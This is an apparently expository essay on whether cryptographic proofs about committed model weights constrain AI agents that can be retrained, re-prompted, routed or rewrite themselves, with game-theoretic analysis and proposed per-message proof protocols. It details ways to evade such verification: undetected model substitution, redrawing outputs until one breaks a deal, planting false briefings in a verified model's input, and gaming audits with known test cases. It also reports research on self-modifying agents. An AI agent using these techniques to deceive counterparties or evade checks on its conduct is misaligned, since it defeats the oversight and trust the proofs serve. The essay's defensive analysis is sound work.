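# Whether a proof about committed model weights binds an AI agent that can modify or replace itself

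## What a proof about committed weights establishes

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts on somebody's behalf, for instance by searching, buying, or bargaining with other agents. When two agents negotiate, each side has good reason to ask whether the other's agent will keep an agreement once keeping it becomes expensive, and at what price it will walk away. Handing over the agent's model could answer these questions, but companies usually guard their models as trade secrets, and a negotiator who lets the opponent read its model gives away its walk-away price along with everything else. Cryptography lets a party (the person, organisation or AI system that controls an agent and can change it) publish a short fingerprint of the model and then prove a fact about the model with that fingerprint, while keeping the model secret.

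A proof about committed weights concerns a fixed list of numbers, but the other side cares about what the agent will do next month. Before then, the party can retrain the agent, give it new instructions or replace it, and an agent with access to its own files might do the same to itself. Whether the proof still binds anyone depends on exactly what it proves, which is less than one might expect.

### Weights and agents

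A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. In the basic kind used in *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026), each layer multiplies its input by a grid of numbers, adds another list of numbers, applies a fixed function, and passes the result to the next layer. This report calls all these numbers weights, though specialists call the added ones "biases". Training adjusts them. The architecture, meaning the number and size of the layers and the order of operations, is often public, and many models share one. The weights, a file of perhaps several billion numbers, distinguish a model from others with the same architecture.

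An agent is more than its weights file. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent as the model plus whatever gives it basic functions, such as memory and scaffolding (the code that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its outputs). The paper also points out that two running copies of the same agent can behave differently, because each has its own user, history and tools. For example, two copies with identical weights could have opposite standing instructions, one to honour every deal it signs and the other to sign anything and deliver late. So "agent" has to mean the whole system that acts for a party: weights, prompt, memory, tools, code, and any other models it calls on.

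### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A hash function produces the fingerprint by turning a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. The same file always yields the same string, and changing one weight in its last decimal place yields an unrecognisably different one. Some pairs of files must share a string, because there are more possible files than strings. But for a good 256-bit hash, the best general method of finding such a pair takes about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer can make.

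A commitment scheme adds a little randomness to this. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives as the simplest example a scheme in which the party joins a random string ρ to the message m, hashes the two together, and publishes the result. To open the commitment later, the party reveals m and ρ, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare. The scheme must be *hiding*, meaning that the published string reveals nothing about m, and *binding*, meaning that nobody can feasibly open the same string to two different messages. Hiding requires the randomness, because without it a rival who suspected that an agent ran on some openly published model could hash that model and check for a match.

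A party that opened its commitment would have to show the weights, which is what it wanted to avoid. So it leaves the commitment closed and gives a zero-knowledge proof instead. One side, the prover, convinces the other, the verifier, that a public statement is true, using secret evidence that cryptographers call the witness. Here the witness is the weights and ρ. A proof system of this kind has to satisfy three conditions:

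- **Completeness.** If the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts.
- **Soundness.** If the statement is false, no prover with realistic computing power can get the verifier to accept, except with negligible probability.
- **Zero knowledge.** The verifier learns that the statement is true and learns nothing else about the witness.

Stated precisely, the last condition requires that a procedure without access to the witness can produce fake transcripts that nobody can tell from real ones. If the verifier could have produced such a transcript alone, the verifier can't have learned anything about the weights from the real one.

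### The statement and its parts

Put the two tools together and the party can prove this:

> There exist weights W that open commitment c and satisfy predicate P.

The proof establishes that there exist weights W and commitment randomness ρ such that Commit(W; ρ) = c and P(W) = 1. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the verifier's test in nearly these terms for the case where P concerns a single output of the model. They call the resulting guarantee "commitment-relative" because it applies to whatever weights were committed to in c, without checking them against an outside standard of what they should be.

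"There exist" has its ordinary mathematical sense, as in "there exist two primes whose product is 91". Taken strictly, that is a bit too weak. Because many files share each hash, for almost any c there will be some list of numbers, unknown to everyone, that opens c and satisfies P. What closes this gap is a stronger form of soundness, *knowledge soundness*, which Luck and colleagues require: a prover who convinces the verifier must actually possess a witness, in the sense that an efficient procedure with access to the prover's workings could extract it. Binding then ensures that the prover can't possess two. So the verifier may conclude that the prover had hold of one definite W when making the proof. (Having hold of W is compatible with keeping it on a disk and running something else.)

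"Open commitment c" means only that hashing W with ρ gives c. The predicate P is a yes-or-no test computable from the weights and some public data. Luck and colleagues collect examples from earlier work: the model's error rate on a given test set is below a threshold; its approval rates for two groups differ by less than a threshold; its weights are what a stated training procedure yields on a committed dataset. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets an auditor choose the measure, such as the model's score on a set of requests it ought to refuse. Zhong and colleagues instead prove that *every* input within a small distance of a given one receives the same classification.

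The difference affects what a negotiator could hope to prove. Proving the results of a test on listed inputs is comparatively fast. Liang and colleagues report that a proof for a language model with 13 billion weights takes 131 seconds to generate and under half a second to verify, though these timings cover the model's principal operations, not a full end-to-end proof. Proofs about every input in a region take five minutes to generate and ten seconds to verify, for networks thousands of times smaller, with about 2.9 million weights. On these figures, the owner of a large language model can aim to prove how W behaves on a finite list of cases, but proving that the model never breaks an agreement is well out of reach. Both systems also work on a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, because the proofs don't handle ordinary decimal arithmetic well, so even W is a slightly simplified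 version of the model that most operators would run.

Testing a model on a finite list of cases can mislead badly if the party being tested knows the list in advance. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurer that must prove its model accurate but wants to deny claims. The insurer takes the auditor's test cases with their correct answers, surrounds each one with near-copies labelled "deny", and trains a decision tree on the result, without cheating in the training itself. The tree answers every test case correctly and denies almost everything else. In one of their experiments, a model passed an audit with over 99 per cent accuracy and then scored below 30 per cent on fresh cases from the same source. Of nine published certification schemes they examined, six were at least partly open to such attacks. The remedy is for the party to commit to its model before the auditor draws the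 test cases, as in the protocol of Liang and colleagues. For a negotiator, the test cases must still resemble the situations the deal will produce.

Even if all of that goes well, and P is a well-chosen predicate tested on fresh cases, the statement contains only a commitment, a list of numbers and a test on those numbers. It has no term for a time, a machine or an act, so one can't use c and P to express "The agent that signed the contract at noon was running W." Anything one can express with them is a fact of the same type as the fact about 91. It will be equally true next year, and its truth doesn't depend on any computer.

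### A small case

Imagine a very small agent with three weights. Its only task is to decide whether to keep an agreement. It receives two numbers between 0 and 1: k, the value of future dealings with the other side, and b, the gain from breaking the agreement today. It computes a score

s = 2k − b + 1

and keeps the agreement whenever s is zero or more. Its weights W are (2, −1, 1). Let P be the predicate "s is at least zero for every k and b between 0 and 1". The worst case is k = 0 and b = 1, where s comes to exactly 0, so W satisfies P. This agent keeps its agreements whatever the temptation.

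The agent's party publishes a commitment c to the agent's weights and a proof π that those weights satisfy a property P. The other party runs the verification procedure on c, P and π. The procedure accepts, and the two parties sign a deal.

A week later the party fine-tunes the agent, meaning it trains the agent further on new examples. Each small training update computes new weights from the old ones and the latest data. Suppose the second weight moves from −1 to −1.5. The new weights W′ are (2, −1.5, 1), and at k = 0 and b = 1 the score is now −0.5, so the agent breaks the agreement.

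The other side still has c, P and π. A commitment to W′ would give a different string c′, but the party has no reason to publish one. If the other side runs the verification again, the inputs are the same, so the result is too. That result is still correct, because (2, −1, 1) satisfies P and always will. Every cryptographic guarantee has held. Soundness prevents the party from proving that W′ satisfies P, but nobody has asked for that proof. If the fine-tuning had instead moved the first weight from 2 to 3, the new agent would be as reliable as the old one, and the other side would see the same three items.

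An agent can depart from W without retraining, for example through a new prompt or a call to a second model.

### Two senses of "bind"

Some of the confusion here comes from two meanings of "binding." A cryptographic commitment is binding if one published string can't feasibly be opened to two different sets of weights, which is a relation between a string and a file. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) uses the sense common in research on bargaining, where an actor makes a commitment by binding itself to a course of action, so that going back on it becomes impossible or costly. Constraining an AI agent's conduct in this way would require W to determine the acts the deal covers for as long as the deal runs.

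A commitment fixes which weights it can be opened to, but whoever made it can still edit the weights on their disk. The wording of some technical papers can obscure this. Liang and colleagues write that their trainer cannot modify her weights once she has committed to them. This is true only of the weights the commitment opens to, which is enough for their purpose of auditing one saved version of a model. Luck and colleagues say that commitments prevent a provider from switching models after an audit. This holds in their scheme only because the provider also attaches to each answer a separate proof that the committed model produced it.

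To break the first kind of binding, a party would have to find two files with the same hash, whereas to break the second it only has to load a different file, as companies routinely do when they update a product. Chan and colleagues' open questions about certificates for agents in general include how anyone can verify that a certificate corresponds to the agent they are dealing with, and when to revoke one, because claims about an agent's behaviour may go out of date the longer it operates. Both questions apply fully to a proof about committed weights, even though it is a certificate with unusually strong guarantees about its content.

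### Why bargainers want such proofs

If the proof is so limited, why would anyone want it? The best answer comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from a puzzle: war is costly, so there should nearly always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Why do rational leaders sometimes fail to reach it? He defends two main answers. One is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and each has an incentive to misrepresent them to get a better deal. The other is the commitment problem: a settlement exists that both would prefer, but at least one side would have an incentive to go back on it. (He allows a third possibility, disputes over things that can't be divided, but finds it less convincing, and Powell (2006) later argued that these are really commitment problems too.)

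Fearon's example of private information is the war of 1904 between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put his own side's chances at about even. If Japan had been able to convey what it knew, Russia might have made concessions. But the Russians had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

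A zero-knowledge proof removes both obstacles, at least when the disputed fact is about weights. Its soundness gives the other party reason to believe the claim, while its zero-knowledge property keeps the disclosure from spoiling the plan. Hammond and colleagues therefore list cryptography among the tools that could let AI agents disclose private information verifiably. They also cite an economic argument that such disclosure tends to spread. Once the parties with the most reassuring agents offer proof, those that offer none start to look suspicious, so the parties with the next most reassuring agents have reason to follow, and so on.

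The commitment problem, by contrast, can arise even when nobody has any secrets. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would like best of all to shoot the other in the back. Both know this, and without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to shoot. He makes the same point formally with first-strike advantages. Suppose a prize is worth 1, whoever attacks first wins it with probability 0.7, and fighting costs each side 0.1. Attacking first is then worth 0.6 to either side. No division of the prize gives both sides 0.6, so under any division at least one side would gain by a surprise attack. Yet if both attack at once, with even odds, each can expect only 0.4, less than the 0.5 each would get from an equal split. Better information doesn't help them, since they already agree on all these values.

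AI agents seem to have a way out of the commitment problem that gunslingers lack, but only if their weights fix their future conduct. If they did, whether an agent will keep its word would depend on what the agent is like now, and a proof that W never strikes first would answer the question. The commitment problem would become an information problem, which is the kind that proofs can solve. I think this is the idea's main attraction. But the proof leaves a party free to run something other than W, and a party that stands to gain 0.6 by striking first has the same incentive to do so after the proof as before it.

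## The case that the proof does not bind the agent

A sceptic can accept all of the cryptography and still ask how a running system could show another system what code it is running now, and what code it will run next month, when the agreement falls due. Answering the first question would not settle the second, because the party can replace the code before then.

These questions arise even for optimistic proposals. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni ask whether artificial general intelligences (AGIs, systems about as capable as people at most tasks) could avoid damaging fights with each other. They suggest that AGIs could copy themselves and let their counterparts inspect the copies until the counterparts understood what commitments were in place. But a counterpart would need to be able to tell a true copy from a fake prepared for the inspection. Clifton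 and his co-authors acknowledge that it may be hard to verify that a disclosure is genuine, but only briefly, when discussing civilisations of AGIs in the far future.

Open-source game theory studies players who can read each other's programs. Work in this field rarely addresses whether a proof about an agent's weights binds an agent that can modify or replace itself, because it usually assumes that the program a player reads is the program that player will face.

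### Games between programs

Caspar Oesterheld, who researches cooperation between AI systems, describes a simple version of the prisoner's dilemma in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan. Each of two players either defects, which adds 1 to its own score, or cooperates, which adds 3 to the other's. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and finish with 1 each, although each would have had 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player could do better by changing only its own choice.

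Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, has each player submit a computer program instead of choosing directly. A shared computer runs both programs, and each program can read the other's text as a file. Suppose both players submit this one:

> If the other player's program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 3. If a player submits any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by changing its program, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

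He also proves a much more general result. In any game, suitable programs can support every combination of payoffs that the game allows, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff. Oesterheld gives an unequal example in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60 per cent of the time, for average scores of 1.8 and 3.4 respectively. This arrangement is stable because both scores are higher than the 1 that each player would get if the programs punished a departure from it by defecting.

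The test for identical text is fragile, since one extra space would make two otherwise equal programs defect against each other. Later programs look for a proof instead. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, work with one called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). It cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem implies that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each has to prove something about the other's search for proofs. No opponent can exploit DupocBot by defecting while it cooperates. These properties are very close to what a bargainer would want from a proof about weights.

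All these results depend on the submitted program being the one that plays. In Tennenholtz's model, a shared computer ensures this. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, assume that each institution can see the other's "true operating procedures". DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, have players submit programs to play on their behalf, but regard such powers of commitment and transparency as out of reach for current systems. They offer their results as an upper bound on how well advanced agents could cooperate.

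In a tournament, it is harmless to assume that an agent runs the code it discloses. Filan recalls entering one in which players submitted short JavaScript programs. The organisers had the code, so each player's submitted program was the one that played. When two companies negotiate, there is no organiser to ensure this. Oesterheld imagines a charity that publishes the code it uses to decide its donations, so that other charities can respond to it. Reading the code would not tell the other charities whether the charity uses it.

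Tennenholtz also assumes that the players perform the actions their programs select. He explains that the shared computer only works out which actions those are and need not have the authority to carry them out. So a program might select "cooperate" on an honest computer while its owner does something else. His theorem sets this case aside, but it matters a good deal for an agent that signs contracts.

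### Without the shared computer

In the earlier game with scores of 1 and 3, a player could show the program that tests for identical text but run one that always defects. The opponent's program finds the two texts identical and cooperates, so the cheat scores 4 and the opponent 0. The opponent can foresee this and cheat in the same way, in which case both score 1 again, even though the programs they show still match.

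Duclaux and colleagues have a theorem that covers such cases. They study games in which each program receives only partial information about its opponent. A player has what they call undetectable deviations if it can always swap its program for another that looks the same to the opponent and takes whatever action the player prefers. They prove that when both players have undetectable deviations, the stable outcomes of the program game are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. (The theorem concerns equilibria in which nobody randomises.)

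Suppose the players had settled on some other outcome. Then at least one of them could do better with a different action, given what the other does. That player swaps in a lookalike program that takes the better action. The opponent's program receives the same information as before, so it acts as before. The player who made the swap gains, so the original outcome was not stable.

A proof about committed weights fits this theorem closely. The other side sees the same c and π whatever agent the party runs, so it cannot detect any deviation. In the prisoner's dilemma, this brings back mutual defection. The two sides keep only the agreements they would have kept without any proof.

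The theorem does allow for better evidence. Duclaux and colleagues found in prisoner's dilemma experiments that programs with more information about each other sustained more cooperation. They leave open whether this holds in general, but the finding suggests that even imperfect evidence about which agent is actually running could preserve part of the result.

### Kinds of substitution

A party substitutes when it lets anything other than the committed weights decide an act the deal covers. It can do this in many ways, most of them routine. The table lists the main ones and shows whether each would change the hash of the file that holds W.

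| Substitution | What happens | Does the hash of W's file change? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or editing | The numbers in the file change | Yes |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights modifies the model's calculations | Only if the party merges it into the file |
| New prompt, memory or code | W receives different inputs, or the code around it uses its outputs differently | No |
| Routing | Another program sends some requests to a different model | No |
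| Delegation | The agent hands a task to another agent | No |
| Successor | A new agent takes over the role | No, though the successor's own file has a different hash |
| Override | Someone at the party cancels or alters what the agent decided | No |

The published commitment c is the same in every row. The last column concerns a fresh hash, which would help the other side only if someone computed it from the file actually in use.

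An adapter is a way to retrain a large model with relatively little computation. The party leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, which the software applies while the model runs. In one common design, the add-on to a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights consists of two grids of 4,096 by 8, or about 65,000 new numbers beside nearly 17 million old ones. If the party stores the new numbers in a separate file, W's file doesn't change.

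The party can change the prompt without retraining the agent, and a new prompt can take it outside the finite list of cases the proof covers. If the party adds "treat delivery dates as targets" to the prompt, the weights W stay the same, but the agent starts to deliver late.

The hash of the weights also changes for innocent reasons. Many operators round a model's weights to save memory, which produces a different file but usually very similar behaviour. An alarm based on this hash would therefore miss most of the changes in the table and go off during ordinary maintenance.

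When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, it used a router to send each request to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons at length. Once users reached their usage limits, smaller versions of both models handled their requests. A customer could not have used a commitment to any one model's weights to determine which model wrote a given reply.

### Agents that already change themselves

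In all the cases so far, the party makes the change or sets it up. Some research systems now change themselves, and the best-known example does so without changing any weights. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a single coding agent, which consisted of a language model with frozen weights and a short program that let the model run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, an agent from a growing archive examined the logs of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The researchers tested each new version and kept it if it worked and could still edit code.

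The agents' success rate rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on a second set of programming tasks in several languages. Hashes of the weights taken before and after would have matched. Since an agent's performance can more than double while W stays fixed, it would be odd to assume that its conduct in a negotiation depends on W alone. An agent can also switch models. For the second set of tasks, the agents rewrote themselves with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then took the tests with OpenAI's o3-mini.

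Some agents change themselves while running. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools mid-job. Such an agent could change between signing a contract and carrying it out, even if nobody at the party intervened. The survey also describes Gödel Agent, which uses monkey patching, a technique that replaces parts of a program in memory while it runs, so the files on disk can stay the same. Zhang and colleagues had kept the procedure that selects and archives new versions fixed. In Gödel Agent and a newer system called Hyperagents, the procedure for self-modification can itself be modified, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

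Other systems change the weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write its own training examples and choose its training settings. Ordinary fine-tuning then used these to make lasting changes to its weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed the training step by blocking every training tool. They gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to its own weights file and its graded answers to practice problems, and allowed it a limited number of test runs. The model had to work out which weights to change and write the new values itself.

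In the first eight sessions of the main protocol, the model withdrew its edits five times and submitted them three times. The best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 unseen mathematics problems. That edit increased one kind of parameter by 0.5 throughout the network, which made the model less likely to run out of space before finishing an answer. The sessions that produced the largest gains each took a few hours on a single graphics processor. Smaller models from the same family did badly, and one with 9 billion weights reduced its own accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero.

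These experiments show that the technical means for an AI system to rewrite itself exist and require few resources. They also show that an honest party could lose W by accident if it left a self-improvement process running after signing. They are not evidence that a deployed agent would rewrite itself to escape a bargain, because none of them involved a negotiation, and in all of them researchers had given the system the power to change itself so that it could improve its test scores.

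### What the proof is worth

Suppose A offers a proof about its agent's weights, and B must decide whether to sign a deal. B gets 50 if A's side honours the deal, 0 if A's side breaks it, and 30 if there is no deal. If p is the chance that A's side honours the deal, signing is worth 50p to B, so B should sign only if p is at least 0.6.

Let q be the probability that W, and not a substitute, decides the acts that the deal covers. Let h be the chance that W would honour the deal, and s the chance that a substitute would. Then

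p = qh + (1 − q)s.

In the strongest case, the proof shows that W would honour this deal in every circumstance that might arise. This raises h to 1 but leaves s unchanged, because the proof doesn't cover substitutes. If q also stays the same, p rises by q(1 − h), where h is the value before the proof.

If h = 0.5 and s = 0.2, then without a proof p is 0.2 + 0.3q. This never exceeds 0.5, so B refuses however sure it is that W will be in charge. With the proof, p is 0.2 + 0.8q, which reaches 0.6 when q reaches 0.5.

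| q | p without the proof | p with the proof | Value to B of signing after the proof | What B gains from the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.40 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.425 | 0.80 | 40 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50 | 20 |

The last column compares signing with the 30 that B gets by walking away. At q = 0.25, the proof makes the deal considerably safer, but B still refuses, so it gains nothing. The proof changes B's decision only when q is above 0.5.

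The threshold also depends on what the substitutes would be like. If A tends to replace its agent only for routine upgrades, s might be 0.5, and B could sign with q as low as 0.2. If A replaces its agent only to break the deal, s is close to 0, and q must be at least 0.6.

### Why q falls

A has some control over q, which has been a fixed number so far. Suppose A would gain G by breaking the deal and lose k by substituting, where k covers the engineering work plus the penalty for being noticed multiplied by the chance of being noticed. With h at 1 and s at 0.2, substitution raises the chance of a breach by 0.8, so it is worth 0.8G to A. A will substitute whenever 0.8G is more than k.

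Suppose B doesn't know G and thinks every value between 0 and 40 is equally likely. A keeps W in charge only if G is at most k/0.8, so q = k/32. B needs q to be at least 0.5, so k must be at least 16. At k = 4, q is 0.125 and B refuses. If substitution costs nothing and nobody can see it, k and q are both 0, because any party with something to gain will substitute. Fearon's commitment problem then remains despite the proof, and even parties that would have kept their word lose the deal because B can't tell them from the rest.

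The proof can lower q. Suppose W would break the deal half the time. A party that wanted a breach would then have less reason to substitute, because the swap would raise the chance of one by only 0.3. If k = 9.6, q is 9.6/12, or 0.8, and p is 0.44. If A instead offers a W that it can prove would always honour the deal, A can get a breach only by substituting, so q falls to 9.6/32, or 0.3, and p is again 0.44. The exact tie in p depends on the assumption that every value of G is equally likely, but q would fall without that assumption, because a party bent on a breach gains more by replacing a more reliable W.

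### Reputation and the cost of substitution

One reply is that substitution usually has drawbacks and can usually be detected. Parties often deal with each other repeatedly, and cooperation can be an equilibrium when players repeat the prisoner's dilemma without a known end. In Oesterheld's version, a player who cheats a cooperative partner gains 1 point once, then loses 2 points in every later round if the partner stops cooperating. If there is always at least a one-third chance of another round, a player can't expect to gain by cheating.

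Reputation affects the calculation by raising k. Suppose B or somebody else notices half of all substitutions, and A loses business worth 40 whenever that happens. That adds 20 to k, so q is at least 0.625, p is at least 0.7, and B should sign.

A good proof makes reputation more effective, although the sceptic will point out that reputation can also lead parties to keep promises without any proof, so perhaps the proof adds nothing. When an agent with unproven weights breaks a deal, the party it acts for can blame a malfunction, and nobody can tell whether that party cheated. If the proof covers the situation, W would have honoured the deal, so a breach means that something other than W made the decision. A can then no longer use the malfunction excuse, and its future customers have clearer grounds for avoiding it.

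Reputation, though, is weakest when the stakes are highest. It does little to restrain a party that plans to leave the market, can come back under another name, or would gain more from one breach than from all its future business. It also fails if nobody notices the breach, as when an agent promises to keep information confidential and then secretly uses it.

The difficulty of making a substitute gives less protection. Editing weights carries some risk, and Fan and colleagues' smaller models ruined themselves this way, but their largest model succeeded with an afternoon of computing. A new prompt takes a minute to type. For most agents, then, nearly all of k has to come from the chance that somebody will notice the substitution.

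## The case for proving every message the agent sends

If A can easily replace W without anyone noticing, a proof about W gives B very little assurance. Cryptographers have a way around this that doesn't require inspecting A's computers. B announces that it will accept a message from A's agent only with a proof of inference (inference means running a trained model), which shows that the committed weights produce that message from a given input. A can then run whatever it likes. If a retrained model or an employee writes something that W would not have written, A has no valid proof to attach, and B ignores the message.

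### Commit, certify, prove

Luck and colleagues set out the procedure for their insurer, whose customers want to know that the model that passed the audit is the one judging their claims. For A and B it would go like this:

1. A publishes the commitment c to its weights W.
2. A proves to an auditor, or to B directly, that W satisfies the predicate P. The auditor may sign c to record the result.
3. Whenever A's agent has to answer an input x, A sends the reply y together with a proof that W computes y from x.

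Every proof in step 3 uses the same c as step 2. Because the commitment is binding, A can't certify a reliable model and then answer with another. Gong and colleagues list four public items in the statement behind each reply: the model's architecture, the input, the output and the commitment. In words:

> There exist weights W that open commitment c, and with these weights the declared architecture turns input x into output y.

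B can check this quickly without seeing W, although the calculation may have billions of steps. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main family of systems does this. The prover first writes the model as additions and multiplications of whole numbers modulo a large prime, with look-up tables for functions that don't fit this form. Most numbers in a layer are then long sums of products, and the sumcheck protocol lets the verifier check these sums without adding them up.

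Suppose the prover claims that h(a, b) = 2a + 3b + ab sums to 11 over the four cases in which a and b are each 0 or 1. The prover sums h over b only and sends the result, 5a + 3. The verifier checks that the values of this formula at a = 0 and a = 1, 3 and 8, sum to 11. It then picks a random value for a, say 4, where the formula gives 23. The prover sends h(4, b), which is 8 + 7b, and the verifier checks that its values at b = 0 and b = 1 sum to 23. Finally, the verifier picks b = 5 and compares 8 + 35 with h(4, 5). Both are 43, so it accepts.

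A prover that had claimed 12 would have needed to send a false formula in the first round. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random value from a very large range would almost certainly expose the lie. A sum of 2^m terms takes only m rounds. The verifier works back through the layers in this way until it reaches the committed weights, and random masks hide the values it sees on the way. In practice, the prover gets the random values by hashing its messages so far, so A can produce the whole proof alone and attach it to the reply.

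Unlike the certificate about W, the new statement can refer to an act, because y can be an offer, a signature or an order to pay. It still doesn't refer to any machine, so A could run some other model that happened to give the same reply, and the proof would be just as valid. B has no reason to mind, because B wanted A's conduct to match what W would do, and any reply with a valid proof does match. If a deal covers only replies with valid proofs, then q, the probability that W decides the acts the deal covers, could be close to 1 without anyone knowing what A runs.

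### What the input has to contain

That conclusion depends heavily on x. Suppose the public statement includes only B's latest message, and A supplies the rest of the input privately. Language models will repeat almost any sentence if the prompt tells them to. So A could put the reply it wants in the private input, along with the instruction "answer with exactly these words". It could then produce a valid proof that W computes this reply from an input that contains B's message.

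The statement therefore has to fix the prompt. A may not want to reveal the prompt, since it may contain A's walk-away price, but A can commit to it as it did to the weights and prove with each message that the input begins with the committed text. The certificate then has to cover W together with that prompt, because B can learn little from a good score under a neutral prompt about how W behaves when told to treat delivery dates as targets.

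W's reply also depends on the conversation so far. If A could delete its own earlier promise from the record, W would answer as if nobody had made one. *VCT* (2026), a proposal for verifiable conversation records, points out that only the companies running language models control how these histories are stored and presented. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) uses a chain of hashes to prevent edits to the history. After each turn, the agent's program hashes everything so far, including the new message, the model's answer and any tool results. The next turn's proof takes that hash as an input. Changing a word in the second turn would change every later hash. The model still reads the text itself, so the proof must also show that this text produces the published hash. B has its own copy of the messages, so it can check that part of the record.

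Finally, B has to know that a proof was made for the current deal. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) covers proofs about data that agents exchange. Each proof includes a number chosen for that request, a reference to the action it authorises, and the identities of both agents. Proofs of inference need similar labels, or A could reuse an old acceptance in a new deal.

With all this in x, most of the substitutions that defeated the bare certificate leave A without a proof:

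| Substitution | Can A still attach a valid proof? |
|---|---|
| Retraining, editing or an adapter | Not if the change alters the reply |
| New prompt or memory | Only if the statement leaves that part of the input open |
| Routing | Not if the other model's reply differs from W's |
| Delegation | Not for the other agent's own messages, but W can still reply to material that agent wrote |
| Successor | Only if it keeps a copy of W and sends W's replies |
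| Override | Not for an altered message, but A can withhold one |

This protection takes away some of an honest party's flexibility. A can't upgrade its agent during the deal unless B accepts a new commitment and a new certificate. If an agent overwrites W while trying to improve itself and has no backup, it can no longer send anything that B will accept. An agent that rewrites itself but keeps a copy of W can still use the old weights to produce messages that B will accept.

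### Redrawing until the reply suits

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually draws one at random, so the same input can lead to different replies. If A controls the randomness, it can run W repeatedly, choose which reply to send, and prove only that one.

Suppose that, for some input, W has a 1 per cent chance of producing a reply that breaks the agreement. In 300 independent draws, the chance of at least one such reply is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. A can redraw with little extra compute, because it has to prove only the reply it keeps. An error rate measured on random draws is therefore a poor guide to the behaviour of a party that can choose among the draws.

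Gong and colleagues describe the usual remedy, a public, committed seed. The software generates all its random choices from this number, so fixing it ensures that the same weights and input always give the same reply. The arithmetic must also match, so an honest A must send the reply computed by the rounded copy of W, even if the version it would normally run gives a different one.

The timing of the seed also matters, because if A picks it after seeing x, A can try 300 seeds instead of 300 draws. A and B can prevent this by choosing the seed together. A commits to a number, B sends its own, A reveals its number, and a hash of the two becomes the seed, so neither side can steer the result.

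Any part of the input that A can still vary can serve as a seed. If ten words in A's notes can each be spelled two ways, A can try 2^10, or 1,024, slightly different inputs. Each may produce a different reply, even if the software always picks the most probable token. A therefore has to commit to its notes, as well as its own number, before B sends its number.

### False briefings, silence and acts without messages

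Even with the input and the seed fixed, W decides only on the information it receives. A could run a second model that would break deals. Without writing to B, this model could write the briefing that W reads and falsely state in it that B agreed by telephone to a June delivery. W, which always keeps its agreements, would then schedule the delivery for June. Every proof would be valid, because P covers how W responds to its inputs, not whether those inputs are true.

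B could insist that W read only B's messages and documents that both sides trust. This may work for a simple purchase, but an agent that manages a warehouse needs to read A's stock figures, which A supplies.

The seed allows only one reply per turn, but A can also withhold that reply, blame a lost connection and ask to restart with a new seed. Each restart gives A another chance at a reply it prefers. B can set deadlines, count the restarts and treat silence as a refusal. If the deal required A's agent to send something, such as an order to pay, silence is itself a breach that B will see.

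Many of the acts covered by deals involve no message to B. A's staff can load B's goods onto another customer's lorry, or A can pass B's confidential plans to a rival. B can make some of these acts depend on a proven message if A needs someone else to carry them out. For example, a bank could refuse to release A's deposit without a proof that W had ordered the payment. That doesn't help with acts A can perform alone, such as shooting in Fearon's gunslinger example.

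### From the model to the whole agent

One response to false briefings is to demand proofs for the agent's other steps too. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent as a language model, called the core, plus a set of authorised tools. The core reads the transcript, writes an output and calls tools, whose results are added to the transcript for the next step. The execution trace records all these outputs, calls and results.

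The agent's operator publishes an Agent Identity Document, which lists the core, each tool, and how to verify each one. The hash of this document is the agent's ID, so the agent gets a new ID if the operator lists a different model or tool. To authenticate a message, the operator supplies a proof for every step in the trace. The verifier checks each proof and confirms that the steps fit together, so that what a tool returned in one step is what the core read in the next. A briefing that came from no listed tool would fail this check. If it came from a listed tool, B would at least know which one and could decide whether to trust it.

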